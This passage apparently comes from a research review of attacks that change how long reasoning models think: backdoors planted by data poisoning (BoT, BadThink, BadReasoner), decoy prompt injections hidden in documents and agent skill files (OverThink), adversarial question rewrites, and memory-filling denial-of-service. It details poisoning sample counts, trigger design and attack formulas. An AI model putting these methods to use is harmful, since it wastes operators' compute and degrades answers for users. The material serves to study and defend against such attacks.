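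They tried this on seven open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the AIME 2024 problems. The models went straight to the answer in 90% to 100% of cases. Output length and accuracy both fell by 63% to 97%, depending on the model. In the newer DeepSeek-R1 template, which already opens the thinking block, adding only the closing delimiter, a single token, had the same effect.

The idea came from jailbreaks, attempts to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. A model that begins its reply by agreeing tends to keep complying, because each token depends on the ones before it. Thought delimiters probably work in a similar way. In the model's training data, an answer always follows the closing delimiter, so the model is most likely to write an answer after it.

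The model can already answer after an empty reasoning block, so BoT's fine-tuning only has to train it to close the block immediately when the trigger appears. A backdoor that inserts a false step into the middle of a trace probably requires the model to learn more, because the right place and wording vary by question.

Asking the model to skip its thinking does not have the same effect. When Zhu and colleagues instructed two DeepSeek-R1 models to answer directly, the models left the thinking block empty on only about 3% of questions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that other researchers have seen this too. A few hundred training examples can break the model's habit of starting to think, even though a plain request usually can't.

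The template experiment only partly explains why reasoning length is easy to implant. Zhu and colleagues inserted the delimiters themselves, so the result shows what a model does after an empty block, but not how many examples it needs to learn to write one. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests may also need to change only the first few tokens of the reply, so length is not special in this respect. The experiment also does not explain why it is easy to train models to think for longer.

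### Lengthening takes a small shift in when to stop

A simple illustrative model helps here. Suppose that after each step of its reasoning, a model stops with the same probability $q$ and otherwise continues. The expected number of steps is then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,q\,(1-q)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{q}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, it takes 10 steps on average. Lowering that chance to 2% raises the average to 50, so an attacker can make the reasoning trace five times as long with a modest change to one repeated choice.

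The change is also small in terms of what the model computes. A language model first gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If training lowers the logit for stopping by $\delta$ relative to the one for continuing, the expected number of steps becomes

$$1 + e^{\delta}\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

Going from 10 steps to 50 takes a $\delta$ of about 1.7. After that, each further reduction of 0.7 roughly doubles the length.

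Real reasoning models have something like this control. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, at the opening delimiter for math questions of five difficulty levels. They then subtracted the average for the easiest level from the average for each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were longer for harder questions.

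Sheng and colleagues then added a small multiple of this vector to the activations, which lowered the logit of the closing delimiter and lengthened the thinking. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The length of the final answer hardly changed, and the end-of-output token's logit moved much less than the closing delimiter's. This is good evidence that a small internal change can control the length of the thinking separately from that of the answer. But most of the models tested belong to the Qwen family, so the result may not hold for others.

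Engineers who want to save tokens use the same control. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that adjust the closing delimiter's logit and others that suppress words such as "wait". The Deadlock Attack instead makes hesitation words more likely at the end of each step.

The assumption of a constant chance of stopping is wrong, though. Sheng and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the model's activations before it had written any of them. For one DeepSeek-R1 model, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.84. If the chance of stopping stayed constant throughout each question, luck would account for at least half of the variation in length. Even predicting the correct average for every question would then give a correlation of at most about 0.71, unless the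 lengths were averages over several runs.

BadThink's results do not fit a constant chance of stopping after each step either. If a model normally stops with a probability of 10% after each step and the trigger lowers this to 1%, the average trace becomes ten times as long. But some triggered traces would still end early by chance, so only 87% would be more than twice the normal median length. Liu and colleagues used this threshold and reported 100% success in nearly every setting.

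More likely, models estimate how much thinking a question needs, and this estimate then affects when they stop. That could make an attacker's task even easier, because the model reads the trigger before it starts to think, and the backdoor may only have to raise the initial estimate. Text in the input can apparently do this, since Sheng and colleagues' formula predicted longer thinking for questions that a prompt-only attack had altered. But they did not study backdoored models. Measuring whether the trigger moves the activations along the same direction could show whether BadReasoner or BadThink works this way.

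### Some models already change length on cue

Hybrid models learn to turn their thinking on and off in much the same way as a model learns a length backdoor. The developer fine-tunes the model on some questions with a control token for thinking and a full reasoning trace, and on others with a control token for no thinking, an empty thinking block and an answer. BoT's training set has nearly the same form, but uses a secret trigger instead of the public token.

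In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six newer models that offer such a control. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in math, science and programming.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens, thinking → no thinking | Ratio | Accuracy, thinking → no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 26,600 → 14,000 | 1.9 | 11.8% → 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 16,400 → 5,500 | 3.0 | 40.9% → 42.4% |
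| gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | 19,700 → 800 | 25 | 36.4% → 24.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 13,500 → 915 | 15 | 51.5% → 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3,200 → 1,700 | 1.9 | 67.4% → 63.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.1 trillion | 8,900 → 2,400 | 3.7 | 73.9% → 72.3% |

The two models with the widest gaps let users adjust the amount of reasoning, not just turn it on or off. Users choose a level of effort for gpt-oss-20B and set a token budget for Seed-OSS-36B. Still, all six models changed the length of their reasoning in response to a setting, and model size did not determine by how much.

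Thinking and not thinking also seem close together inside a hybrid model. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) calculated the difference between a model's average activations in its two modes, then added it to the activations while the model ran in no-think mode. Without any change to the weights, this closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes on competition math problems in three hybrid models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

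Models have some of what they need for reasoning even before any reasoning training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes studies in which base models had internal directions for backtracking, and in which a very small adapter was enough to bring out reasoning. On this view, reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. That would help explain why BoT works with LoRA and a few hundred samples.

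But the main experiments on BoT, BadReasoner and BadThink used models without a built-in switch, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Marco-o1. If an existing switch makes a length backdoor easier to plant, hybrid models should need fewer poisoned samples than these models did. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### The no-think mode still reasons

When thinking is turned off, much of the reasoning moves into the visible answer, so length is not a simple switch. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* calls this leakage. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size with no thinking mode, wrote 1,729. Another language model judged no-think outputs from three sizes of Qwen3 and found reasoning outside the empty thinking block in 92% to 100% of them.

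Estimates of the leakage differ widely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports an average of 5,022 tokens for the smaller Qwen3-4B in no-think mode on AIME 2024, while *Path-Lock Expert*, from much the same group of researchers, reports 12,506. *Path-Lock Expert* also reports a higher figure for thinking mode, 16,466 tokens compared with 11,410, so it may have used a higher generation cap or different sampling settings.

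Training a model in both modes seems to be part of the reason its no-think answers run long. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* fine-tuned copies of the same base model on 80,000 examples each. On MATH-500, the copy trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens per problem, while the copy trained on a mixture of thinking and direct answers wrote 2,971 in no-think mode. In a separate series of experiments, it took about 140,000 mixed examples to bring the no-think answers down to 776 tokens, close to the 609 that the model wrote before this training.

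*Path-Lock Expert* attributes interference between the two modes to the weights they share. Its researchers gave each mode its own copy of the feed-forward network in every layer and used the control token to select between them. In no-think mode, the modified Qwen3-4B wrote 4,101 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 8,665 for an unmodified version trained in a similar way. A length backdoor has to fit both normal and triggered behavior into one set of weights, so it may suffer from the same interference.

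BoT's few hundred examples and the 140,000 were used to meet different standards, so the gap between them is not strong evidence against the idea that length is easy to implant. BoT counts an attack as successful if the thinking block is empty, which hybrid models already achieve even when reasoning leaks into their answers. The 140,000 examples were needed to make the whole output short. A developer also wants the direct answers to be good, whereas an attacker who removes the thinking does not mind if they get worse.

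BoT may leave less reasoning in the output than an official no-think mode does. With the trigger present, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 390 tokens per MATH-500 problem, while Qwen3-8B wrote 958 with its thinking off. The models and their training data differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

### The answer can stay the same

Poisoned samples for a length backdoor keep the correct answer, so the model learns to answer the same way from clean and poisoned samples, and only the reasoning trace differs. If the backdoor changed the answer, the model would have to learn two conflicting ways to answer. The behavior it learns is also the same for every question: either close the reasoning block immediately or write extra text first.

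Reasoning length can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. With its thinking off, Kimi-K2.5 wrote about a quarter as many tokens, and its accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points. When Sheng and colleagues moderately lengthened the thinking by adding their vector, average accuracy on three math benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points in all five models they tested. Checking such outputs against an answer key would not reveal the change in length.

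A length backdoor can leave the answer correct, which explains how it escapes notice better than it explains how a model learns it. A backdoor that switches the output to German also makes the same change for every question and can leave the answer correct. One that produces gibberish ruins the answer, yet Souly and colleagues planted it reliably too.

The argument also fails when the answer depends on the thinking. Without thinking, Seed-OSS-36B lost almost half of its accuracy, and models backdoored with BoT lost most of their accuracy on competition problems. In BadThink, long padding caused large accuracy losses in the smaller models.

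### How many poisoned samples each behavior needs

If reasoning length were unusually easy to implant, it should need fewer poisoned samples than other behaviors. Published results give only a rough idea of whether it does. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (2024) tested one common attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests, using 100 to 400 poisoned samples. For the same kind of backdoor, *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 in reinforcement learning.

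| Planted behavior | Work | Poisoned samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking block, random tokens as trigger | Zhu and colleagues | 40 of 400 | 100% success |
| Empty thinking block, ordinary phrase as trigger | Zhu and colleagues | Fewer than 80 of 400 | Below 80% success |
| Empty thinking block, ordinary phrase as trigger | Zhu and colleagues | 160 of 400 | 97.6% to 100% success on MATH-500 |
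| Padded trace | Liu and colleagues | 50 of 500 | 100% success |
| Extra checks | Yi and colleagues | 40 of 140 | Longer output with two repetitions than with one |
| Endless repetition, no hidden trigger | Gao and colleagues | 1 of 10 | Output reached the token limit |
| Compliance with harmful requests | *BackdoorLLM* | 100 / 400 | 82.7% / 87.9% success |
| Compliance with harmful requests, through reinforcement learning | Guo and colleagues | About 200, added to 8,000 to 13,000 | 60% to 76% success |
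| Gibberish, planted in pretraining | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Success at every model size |

The length attacks mostly appear near the low end, but the table doesn't prove that length is easier to implant. The experiments used different models, triggers and training settings, and producing an empty thinking block is a much easier test to pass than producing a harmful reply that convinces a judge. A backdoor for harmful replies must also overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

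BoT's weakness at low poisoning ratios may come more from difficulty recognizing the trigger than from difficulty learning to skip reasoning, since 40 poisoned samples were enough when the trigger was a string of random tokens.

The backdoor's success may depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than the ratio. Zhu and colleagues kept the training set at 400 samples, so lowering the ratio also lowered that number. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately in their fine-tuning tests. For a given number of poisoned samples, the success rate barely changed as they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000. If length backdoors behave the same way, 160 poisoned samples might also work in a much larger dataset.

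Training order can matter as well. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into the same batches, the attack needed more poisoned samples overall. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, however many samples each update contains. That number can be small, since BoT's fine-tuning took only 75 updates, with batches of 16 and three passes through 400 samples.

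By contrast, the older *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger models needed higher poisoning rates. In a test on classifying emotions, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA needed a rate of at least 5%, and the 30-billion-parameter version at least 10%, for the attack to work as well as it did on a smaller version. This attack uses several triggers in different parts of the prompt, so the models had a more complicated pattern to learn.

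Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. No published experiment appears to compare reasoning length with other planted behaviors under matched conditions. Such an experiment would use one model, one trigger and one set of clean data. Researchers would train separate copies to skip thinking, pad it, change language, give a wrong answer or comply with harmful requests, using 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 poisoned samples for each behavior. They would also need to judge the whole output, since counting only empty thinking blocks would make skipping look easier to implant than it is.

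### Whether reinforcement learning could plant length

Every length backdoor on a reasoning model described so far used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a direct edit to the weights. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, and a common method gives output $i$ the score

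$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

An attacker who poisons this stage can change the questions but does not write the model's outputs. Guo and colleagues showed that changing the questions is enough to implant a different backdoor. They designed poisoned prompts for which harmful replies earned more reward than refusals, and mixed about 200 of them into ordinary training tasks. With the trigger, the five models they tested gave harmful replies 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. Performance on the ordinary tasks barely dropped.

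The same approach is harder to apply to length. A checker that looks only at the answer gives short and long outputs the same reward if both are correct, so the formula favors neither. Poisoned prompts could affect length only if length changed the chance of a correct answer or was part of the developer's reward.

Skipping is probably harder to plant than lengthening, because thinking leads to more correct answers on difficult questions, so rewarding correct answers discourages skipping. Liu and Honavar saw a strong pull towards thinking even when they trained models only in no-think mode. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning cut the distance between the two modes' activations by more than half, mainly because the no-think activations moved towards the thinking ones. This tendency would help an attacker who wants longer thinking. But the model would also have to think longer on easy questions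 that contain the trigger, where the reward doesn't favor longer thinking.

Developers sometimes reward length directly. Sheng and colleagues cite work that uses reinforcement learning to make models follow a requested length, and Ning and colleagues' comparison includes several methods that use it to teach a model when to think. An attacker who controls the whole training process could add a similar reward that applies only when the trigger is present.

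An earlier attack also planted a length backdoor through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model learns from people's comparisons of outputs and then supplies the reward. Guo and colleagues describe this attack, RankPoison, which corrupted the comparisons so that the trained model wrote much longer outputs when the trigger appeared. No one has tested whether poisoned prompts alone can plant a length backdoor in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

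## Getting the same effect from the prompt alone

An attacker can often change how long a model thinks without planting a backdoor. A prompt-only attack changes the model's input but not its training or weights. These attacks have made reasoning models, including closed models that outsiders cannot retrain, write up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual. It is harder to make a model skip its thinking by changing only the input, so a backdoor gives an attacker a greater advantage in that case.

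### OverThink hides a second problem in a document

Many applications fetch web pages or files and give them to the model along with the user's question. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, assume an attacker who can edit one of these sources. The attacker adds a decoy, an unrelated problem that takes a lot of reasoning. The model works through the decoy in its thinking block, which many services hide, and then answers the user's question as usual. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the document

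$$z^* = \arg\max_{\tilde z}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(q, \tilde z)\big] \quad \text{such that the answer stays about the same}$$

where $q$ is the user's question, $\tilde z$ is an altered version of the document, and $R$ is the number of reasoning tokens.

Models can reason longer about problems that people find easier. Averaged over three models, Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues found that the best decoys have many small steps that a model can check, which gives it many chances to backtrack. Their main experiments used a Markov decision process, in which the model must calculate the long-run value of moving between several states.

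To strengthen the decoy, the researchers had a language model write variations on the best versions so far and measured how much reasoning each produced. Models tended to ignore the decoy when the instructions gave no reason to solve it silently, so the injected text made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's solution.

The attack is often cited, as in *BenchOverflow* by Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), with increases of 18 times on FreshQA and 46 times on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions. The current version of *OverThink* still gives 46 for SQuAD but 13 for FreshQA. Both figures measure reasoning tokens, not time, for OpenAI's o1. The decoy added about 6,600 tokens on FreshQA and 7,300 on SQuAD. As with BadThink's ratios, most of the gap between 13 and 46 comes from the normal traces, which are shorter on SQuAD.

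Across all nine models tested, reasoning became 3 to 13 times as long on FreshQA and 13 to 46 times as long on SQuAD. It grew less on MuSR, a set of long stories that require several steps of inference, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote at most twice as much as usual. Accuracy changed by no more than 5 points on FreshQA. On MuSR, it fell by as much as 14 points and rose by as much as 10, but each of the three MuSR tasks had only 50 questions.

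The attack also works on coding agents. Kumar and colleagues hid decoys in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Reasoning grew by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the programs the agents wrote still passed every test.

### Attacks that rewrite the question

Other attacks change the question itself. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao et al., 2026) splits math problems into premises and a final question, then recombines them with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection. The algorithm swaps questions and premises between problems, deletes some premises and adds unrelated ones. The versions that produce the longest reasoning and the most hesitation words are the most likely to be kept for the next round. The search takes about 60 queries per model and produces problems that contradict themselves or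 lack the information needed to solve them.

The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, is for DeepSeek-R1's longest output on the MATH benchmark, which grew from 467 tokens to 12,206. The model's average output grew nearly as much, from 355 tokens to 8,817, or 24.8 times. For the other three models (Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the average grew only 3.6 to 4.2 times.

DeepSeek-R1's increase stands out mainly because its normal outputs were so short. Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 tokens on the same problems, and if DeepSeek-R1 had normally written that much, its increase would have been 2.4 times. Its baseline is also uncertain, because the paper puts its normal average on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, at 202 tokens in one test and 685 in another.

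Much of the effect doesn't require a search. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH problems from which other researchers had removed a premise, and it averaged 4,323 tokens. Using the genetic algorithm roughly doubled that.

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question but makes it laborious to read. It replaces some of the characters with numeric codes, each in a randomly chosen number base, and adds a note on how to decode them. On HumanEval's programming problems, o3's output grew from 769 tokens to 2,153, while its accuracy stayed at 97.6%. On AIME problems, which already need long reasoning, outputs grew by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.6. Without the note, most of the increase disappeared, probably because the models guessed the encoded words from the surrounding letters.

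RECUR, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tries to trap the model in a loop. It starts with a false claim about a math problem, such as that a wrong answer is correct, which makes the model go back and forth between the claim and its own result. The attacker then extends the reasoning one token at a time, choosing from the five most probable tokens the one with the highest score:

$$H_r(t) = \frac{p(t \mid X)}{H\big(p(\cdot \mid X \oplus t)\big)}$$

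Here $X$ is the text so far, $p(t \mid X)$ is the probability of token $t$, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's next prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The score is high when the model is likely to write $t$ and the token after it would be highly predictable. Repeatedly choosing high-scoring tokens makes the text increasingly predictable, and it can turn into a loop. The attacker trims the looping trace to about 1,000 tokens and uses it as a prompt, because models tend to replay reasoning given to them as input.

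The search needs token probabilities from an open model, but the finished prompts also worked on closed ones. With its reasoning effort set to high, o1 used 6,552 tokens instead of 649. But the tests probably overstate how reliable the attack is. The search found a loop in only 20 of 60 attempts, and the 20 prompts tested appear to be the ones that succeeded. The main tests also removed randomness by setting the temperature to 0. When it was set to 1, the average for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 6,089 tokens to 1,412.

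| Attack | Models | Smallest and largest average increase | Attack text | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | 9 | 1.4 to 46 times | About 330 tokens added | Mostly kept |
| Inconsistent premises | 4 | 1.3 to 25 times | A problem of about 90 to 165 tokens | None to keep |
| ExtendAttack | 4 | 1.1 to 3.6 times | Grows with the share of encoded characters | Mostly kept |
| RECUR | 7 | 4.3 to 11.7 times | About 1,000 tokens | None to keep |

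The OverThink row covers the main text experiments. Only OverThink and ExtendAttack suit an attacker who wants to slow down other people's requests unnoticed. The other two attacks replace the question, so they suit attackers who send their own requests.

Such an attacker may not need a special technique. Feiglin and colleagues found that ordinary requests for very long lists, full texts or endless stories often produce outputs that run to the generation cap. The extra text is in the answer, though, where anyone can see it.

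### Skipping the thinking without training

Simply asking a model to skip its thinking usually fails. In the first BoT paper, Zhu and colleagues found one partial exception, Marco-o1, which left its thinking block empty 56% of the time when told to answer directly.

The revised paper adds a training-free version of BoT. The attacker searches for a suffix $s$, a string of tokens placed after the question $x$, that makes the model as likely as possible to write an empty thinking block:

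$$\min_{s}\; -\log \pi_\theta\big(\langle\;\rangle \mid x \oplus s\big)$$

The search uses gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect this probability, so the attacker needs full access to the model. Zhu and colleagues optimized a separate suffix for every question. Across eight models, this emptied the thinking block on 86% to 100% of MATH-500 problems and 73% to 100% of AIME 2024 problems. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86% less and its accuracy fell by 40% in relative terms, somewhat more than with the trained backdoor. The search took from 8 steps for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 to 211 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

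These success rates apply to an attacker who knows the question in advance. Attacking other people's questions would require a suffix that works on questions the search never used. An attacker without the target's weights would also need a suffix that works on a model it wasn't made on. Zhu and colleagues propose crafting it on open models with a similar architecture and tokenizer. High success with one suffix per question is weak evidence that a suffix would work on new questions or other models. The backdoor, by contrast, uses one fixed trigger that works on whole benchmarks.

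### BadThink's comparison with OverThink

Liu and colleagues compared their backdoor, BadThink, with OverThink on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 50 samples. The reasoning was more than twice the normal median length in 94% of runs with BadThink and 20% with OverThink. Nearly all of OverThink's traces stayed below 3,000 tokens.

The test used OverThink outside its intended setting, which is applications that read documents. In those applications, the decoy can look like material the model needs for its answer. Liu and colleagues gave the model only a math problem with what they call a benign decoy prefix. The *RECUR* and *ExtendAttack* papers also tested OverThink outside its intended setting, and in their tests its effect depended heavily on the model.

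| Tested by | Task | Model | Tokens, normal → with decoy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | SQuAD, with documents | o1 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 |
| Kumar and colleagues | SQuAD, with documents | DeepSeek-R1 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues, *RECUR* | GSM8K | o1, high effort | 649 → 3,942 | 6.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, *RECUR* | GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-14B | 521 → 580 | 1.1 |
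| Zhu and colleagues, *ExtendAttack* | HumanEval | o3-mini | 839 → 9,200 | 11 |
| Zhu and colleagues, *ExtendAttack* | HumanEval | o3 | 769 → 951 | 1.2 |

The *ExtendAttack* figures count the whole output, while the others count only the reasoning. OverThink barely affected the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in the *RECUR* tests either, so Liu and colleagues chose a model on which OverThink does badly. OverThink can also fail on stronger models such as o3, which seems to recognize the decoy as irrelevant and ignore it. The decoy lengthened the output of two open models but also lowered their accuracy on a harder programming benchmark, from 63% to 15% for QwQ and from 65% to 22% for Qwen3-32B.

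The comparison is therefore good evidence that BadThink is more reliable on one small open model solving math problems. It provides little evidence about large closed models that read documents, where Liu and colleagues' attacker could not have installed the backdoor. A fairer test would put the trigger and an optimized decoy into the same documents, use several open models, and count added tokens and correct answers.

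### When a backdoor is worth planting

A backdoor still requires someone to put its trigger into the model's input. An attacker who can slip a trigger into a web page could usually slip in a decoy instead, without needing access to the training data or weights. The main exception is a trigger that honest users type themselves, because the attacker then doesn't have to insert any text.

The extra access gives the attacker a more reliable effect from a shorter input. BadThink's trigger is a few words long and passed the threshold in nearly every test. OverThink's decoy is easy to overlook in a FreshQA input of about 7,300 tokens, but it triples the length of a SQuAD input. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that OverThink is less stealthy in the input than in the output, since a check for out-of-place problems can find the decoy. Such a check has much less to detect when a trigger looks like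 an ordinary request.

Switching to a clean model removes a backdoor, but a prompt-only decoy may work on the new model too. On FreshQA, o3-mini and the newer GPT-5 both normally wrote about 560 reasoning tokens, but the decoy raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But decoys optimized for one model don't always transfer well to another. Those made for o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, while those made for o1-mini lengthened o1's only 2.9-fold.

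A backdoor that lengthens reasoning is rarely worth the trouble against a closed model or an application that reads public web pages. It makes more sense for an attacker who already supplies training data or publishes models, and whose victims run those models on inputs the attacker can't edit. Such an attacker could use an ordinary phrase as the trigger, so that the victims' own users would set it off.

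An attacker has more reason to use a backdoor when the aim is to stop a model from thinking. Directly asking a model not to think mostly fails, and the training-free attack works best with full access to the model and a new search for every question. Hybrid models may be an exception, because they have a control that turns thinking off. If a service accepts that control from user text or a retrieved document, an attacker might need neither a backdoor nor a search.

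## What longer or shorter reasoning costs, and who pays

Longer reasoning uses more computing time, energy and memory, whether a backdoor or a prompt causes it. The cost of an attack depends on how many tokens it adds, how many requests it affects and how much spare capacity the service has. Who pays depends mostly on how the service bills its users.

### What an extra token uses up

A model runs once per token, so the time it takes to answer grows almost in proportion to the answer's length. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 normally took 13.8 seconds to write an average of 525 tokens on GSM8K. With the trigger, it took 106 seconds to write 4,000 tokens. In both cases, it took between 26 and 27 milliseconds per token.

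Energy use also rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens within one model. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a model on AIME problems with its thinking on and off. The model used 313 kilojoules per problem to write 10,506 tokens with thinking on, and 178 kilojoules to write 5,991 tokens with it off, so the energy per token was almost the same. Token counts are a much poorer guide to energy use when comparing different models. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found two models that wrote nearly the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy use. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that reasoning models used 1.7 to 14.3 times as much energy as non-reasoning models of similar size, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways.

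The model also needs memory. For each token in the text, it stores numbers called keys and values, so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the size of this store per token as

$$2 \cdot n_{\text{layers}} \cdot n_{\text{heads}} \cdot d \cdot b$$

where $n_{\text{heads}}$ is the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ is how many numbers each head stores, and $b$ is the number of bytes per number. A model with 36 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 147 kilobytes per token. By the end of a 10,000-token trace, it holds about 1.5 gigabytes, which no other request on the same machine can use.

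A longer trace takes up more memory and holds it for longer, so if the prompt is short, its total memory use over time grows roughly with the square of its length. For example, a trace that is 10 times as long holds about 10 times as much memory on average, for 10 times as long.

### How much the average load rises

Suppose that every request normally has length $L$, and that a share $f$ of requests contains the trigger and becomes $r$ times as long. The average length is then

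$$(1-f)L + f\,r\,L = L\,\big[1 + f(r-1)\big]$$

so the load rises by $f(r-1)$. The table works this out for $f$ = 1%. Its ratios are close to those reported for BadReasoner and for BadThink on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Ratio $r$ | Rise in tokens, $f(r-1)$ | Rise in memory held over time, $f(r^2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 17 | 16% | 288% |
| 60 | 59% | about 3,600% |

The memory column excludes the prompt and is calculated as if the model keeps everything it has written, so it is an upper estimate. Even the rise in tokens can matter to a busy service. If the service normally uses 80% of its computing capacity, the three cases raise that to 82%, 93% and 127%. In the last case, requests arrive faster than the service can finish them, and the queue grows until the service turns some away.

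As an example of the middle case, a service might handle a million requests a month, each with 1,000 output tokens including the reasoning. At the $40 per million output tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, output normally costs $40,000 a month. If the outputs for 1% of requests become 17 times as long, those 10,000 requests add 160 million tokens, or $6,400. This price is only illustrative, since the experiments planted length backdoors in much smaller, cheaper models.

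The formula assumes equal normal lengths, and real traffic mixes easy and hard questions. If each triggered request gains $a$ tokens and the average normal request across the whole service has $\bar{L}$, the load rises by

$$\frac{f\,a}{\bar{L}}$$

BadThink's typical request grew from about 300 tokens to 10,000, a ratio of 33. With that ratio, the simpler formula gives a 32% rise in load when 1% of requests trigger the backdoor. In a service that mostly handles hard problems and averages 3,000 tokens per request, the same 9,700 extra tokens raise the load by only 3.2%. Using a ratio measured on easy questions can therefore overstate the extra load tenfold.

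### How a generation cap bounds the damage

With a generation cap of $N$ tokens, $r$ cannot exceed $N/L$, so the load cannot rise by more than $f(N/L - 1)$. If a normal output is 1,000 tokens and 1% of requests trigger the backdoor, a cap of 4,000 tokens limits the rise to 3%, and a cap of 32,000 limits it to 31%. At Anthropic's price, a 32,000-token output costs $1.28. The cap does not limit how many triggered requests an attacker sends.

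In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a prompt-only attack. They trained a model to write short puzzles that cause very long reasoning, then mixed the puzzles with 100 short factual questions on a server that handled one request at a time. The table shows the results when 10% of requests were malicious. The implied ratio is a malicious request's running time divided by an honest one's, calculated from the share of computing time.

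| Generation cap | Computing time used by malicious requests | Implied ratio | Honest requests per minute, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 8.52 → 4.28 |

Doubling the cap from 4,000 to 8,000 doubled the ratio, but the last doubling raised it by only a third, probably because more outputs ended on their own. The two measures of damage do not fully agree at the highest cap, where honest requests got 36% of the computing time but kept 50% of their normal rate. These requests must therefore have been shorter on average than in the run without an attack, which could easily happen by chance with so few questions.

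The short factual questions also make the attack look worse than it would on a service that handles hard problems, for the same reason as with BadThink.

### Whether other users have to wait

Most servers process requests together in a batch and add a new one as soon as any request finishes, a method called continuous batching. A short request can then finish while a long one is still running.

Wang and colleagues tested how much prompts that cause very long outputs slow down other users. On a server that ran Qwen3-8B in batches of 16, they made 50% to 75% of the requests malicious. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks mostly slow down the attacker's own requests.

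Their proof of this protection assumes that the server has spare capacity and enough memory. When its memory is full, a server has to delay new requests or interrupt running ones and restore their stored context later. Memory sometimes ran out in the main experiments, and the harm was much greater. ExtendAttack, which encodes characters in a question, raised the average wait for a first token on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 0.08 to 13.3 seconds.

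Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that deliberately fills the memory. The attacker estimates how full it is from small delays in the outputs they receive, sends long requests to fill it, and keeps it full with cheaper ones. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, other users' average wait rose from 0.13 seconds to 98 seconds, and the attacker's tokens cost 67 cents. Spreading the model over eight graphics processors provided enough memory to stop the attack from working.

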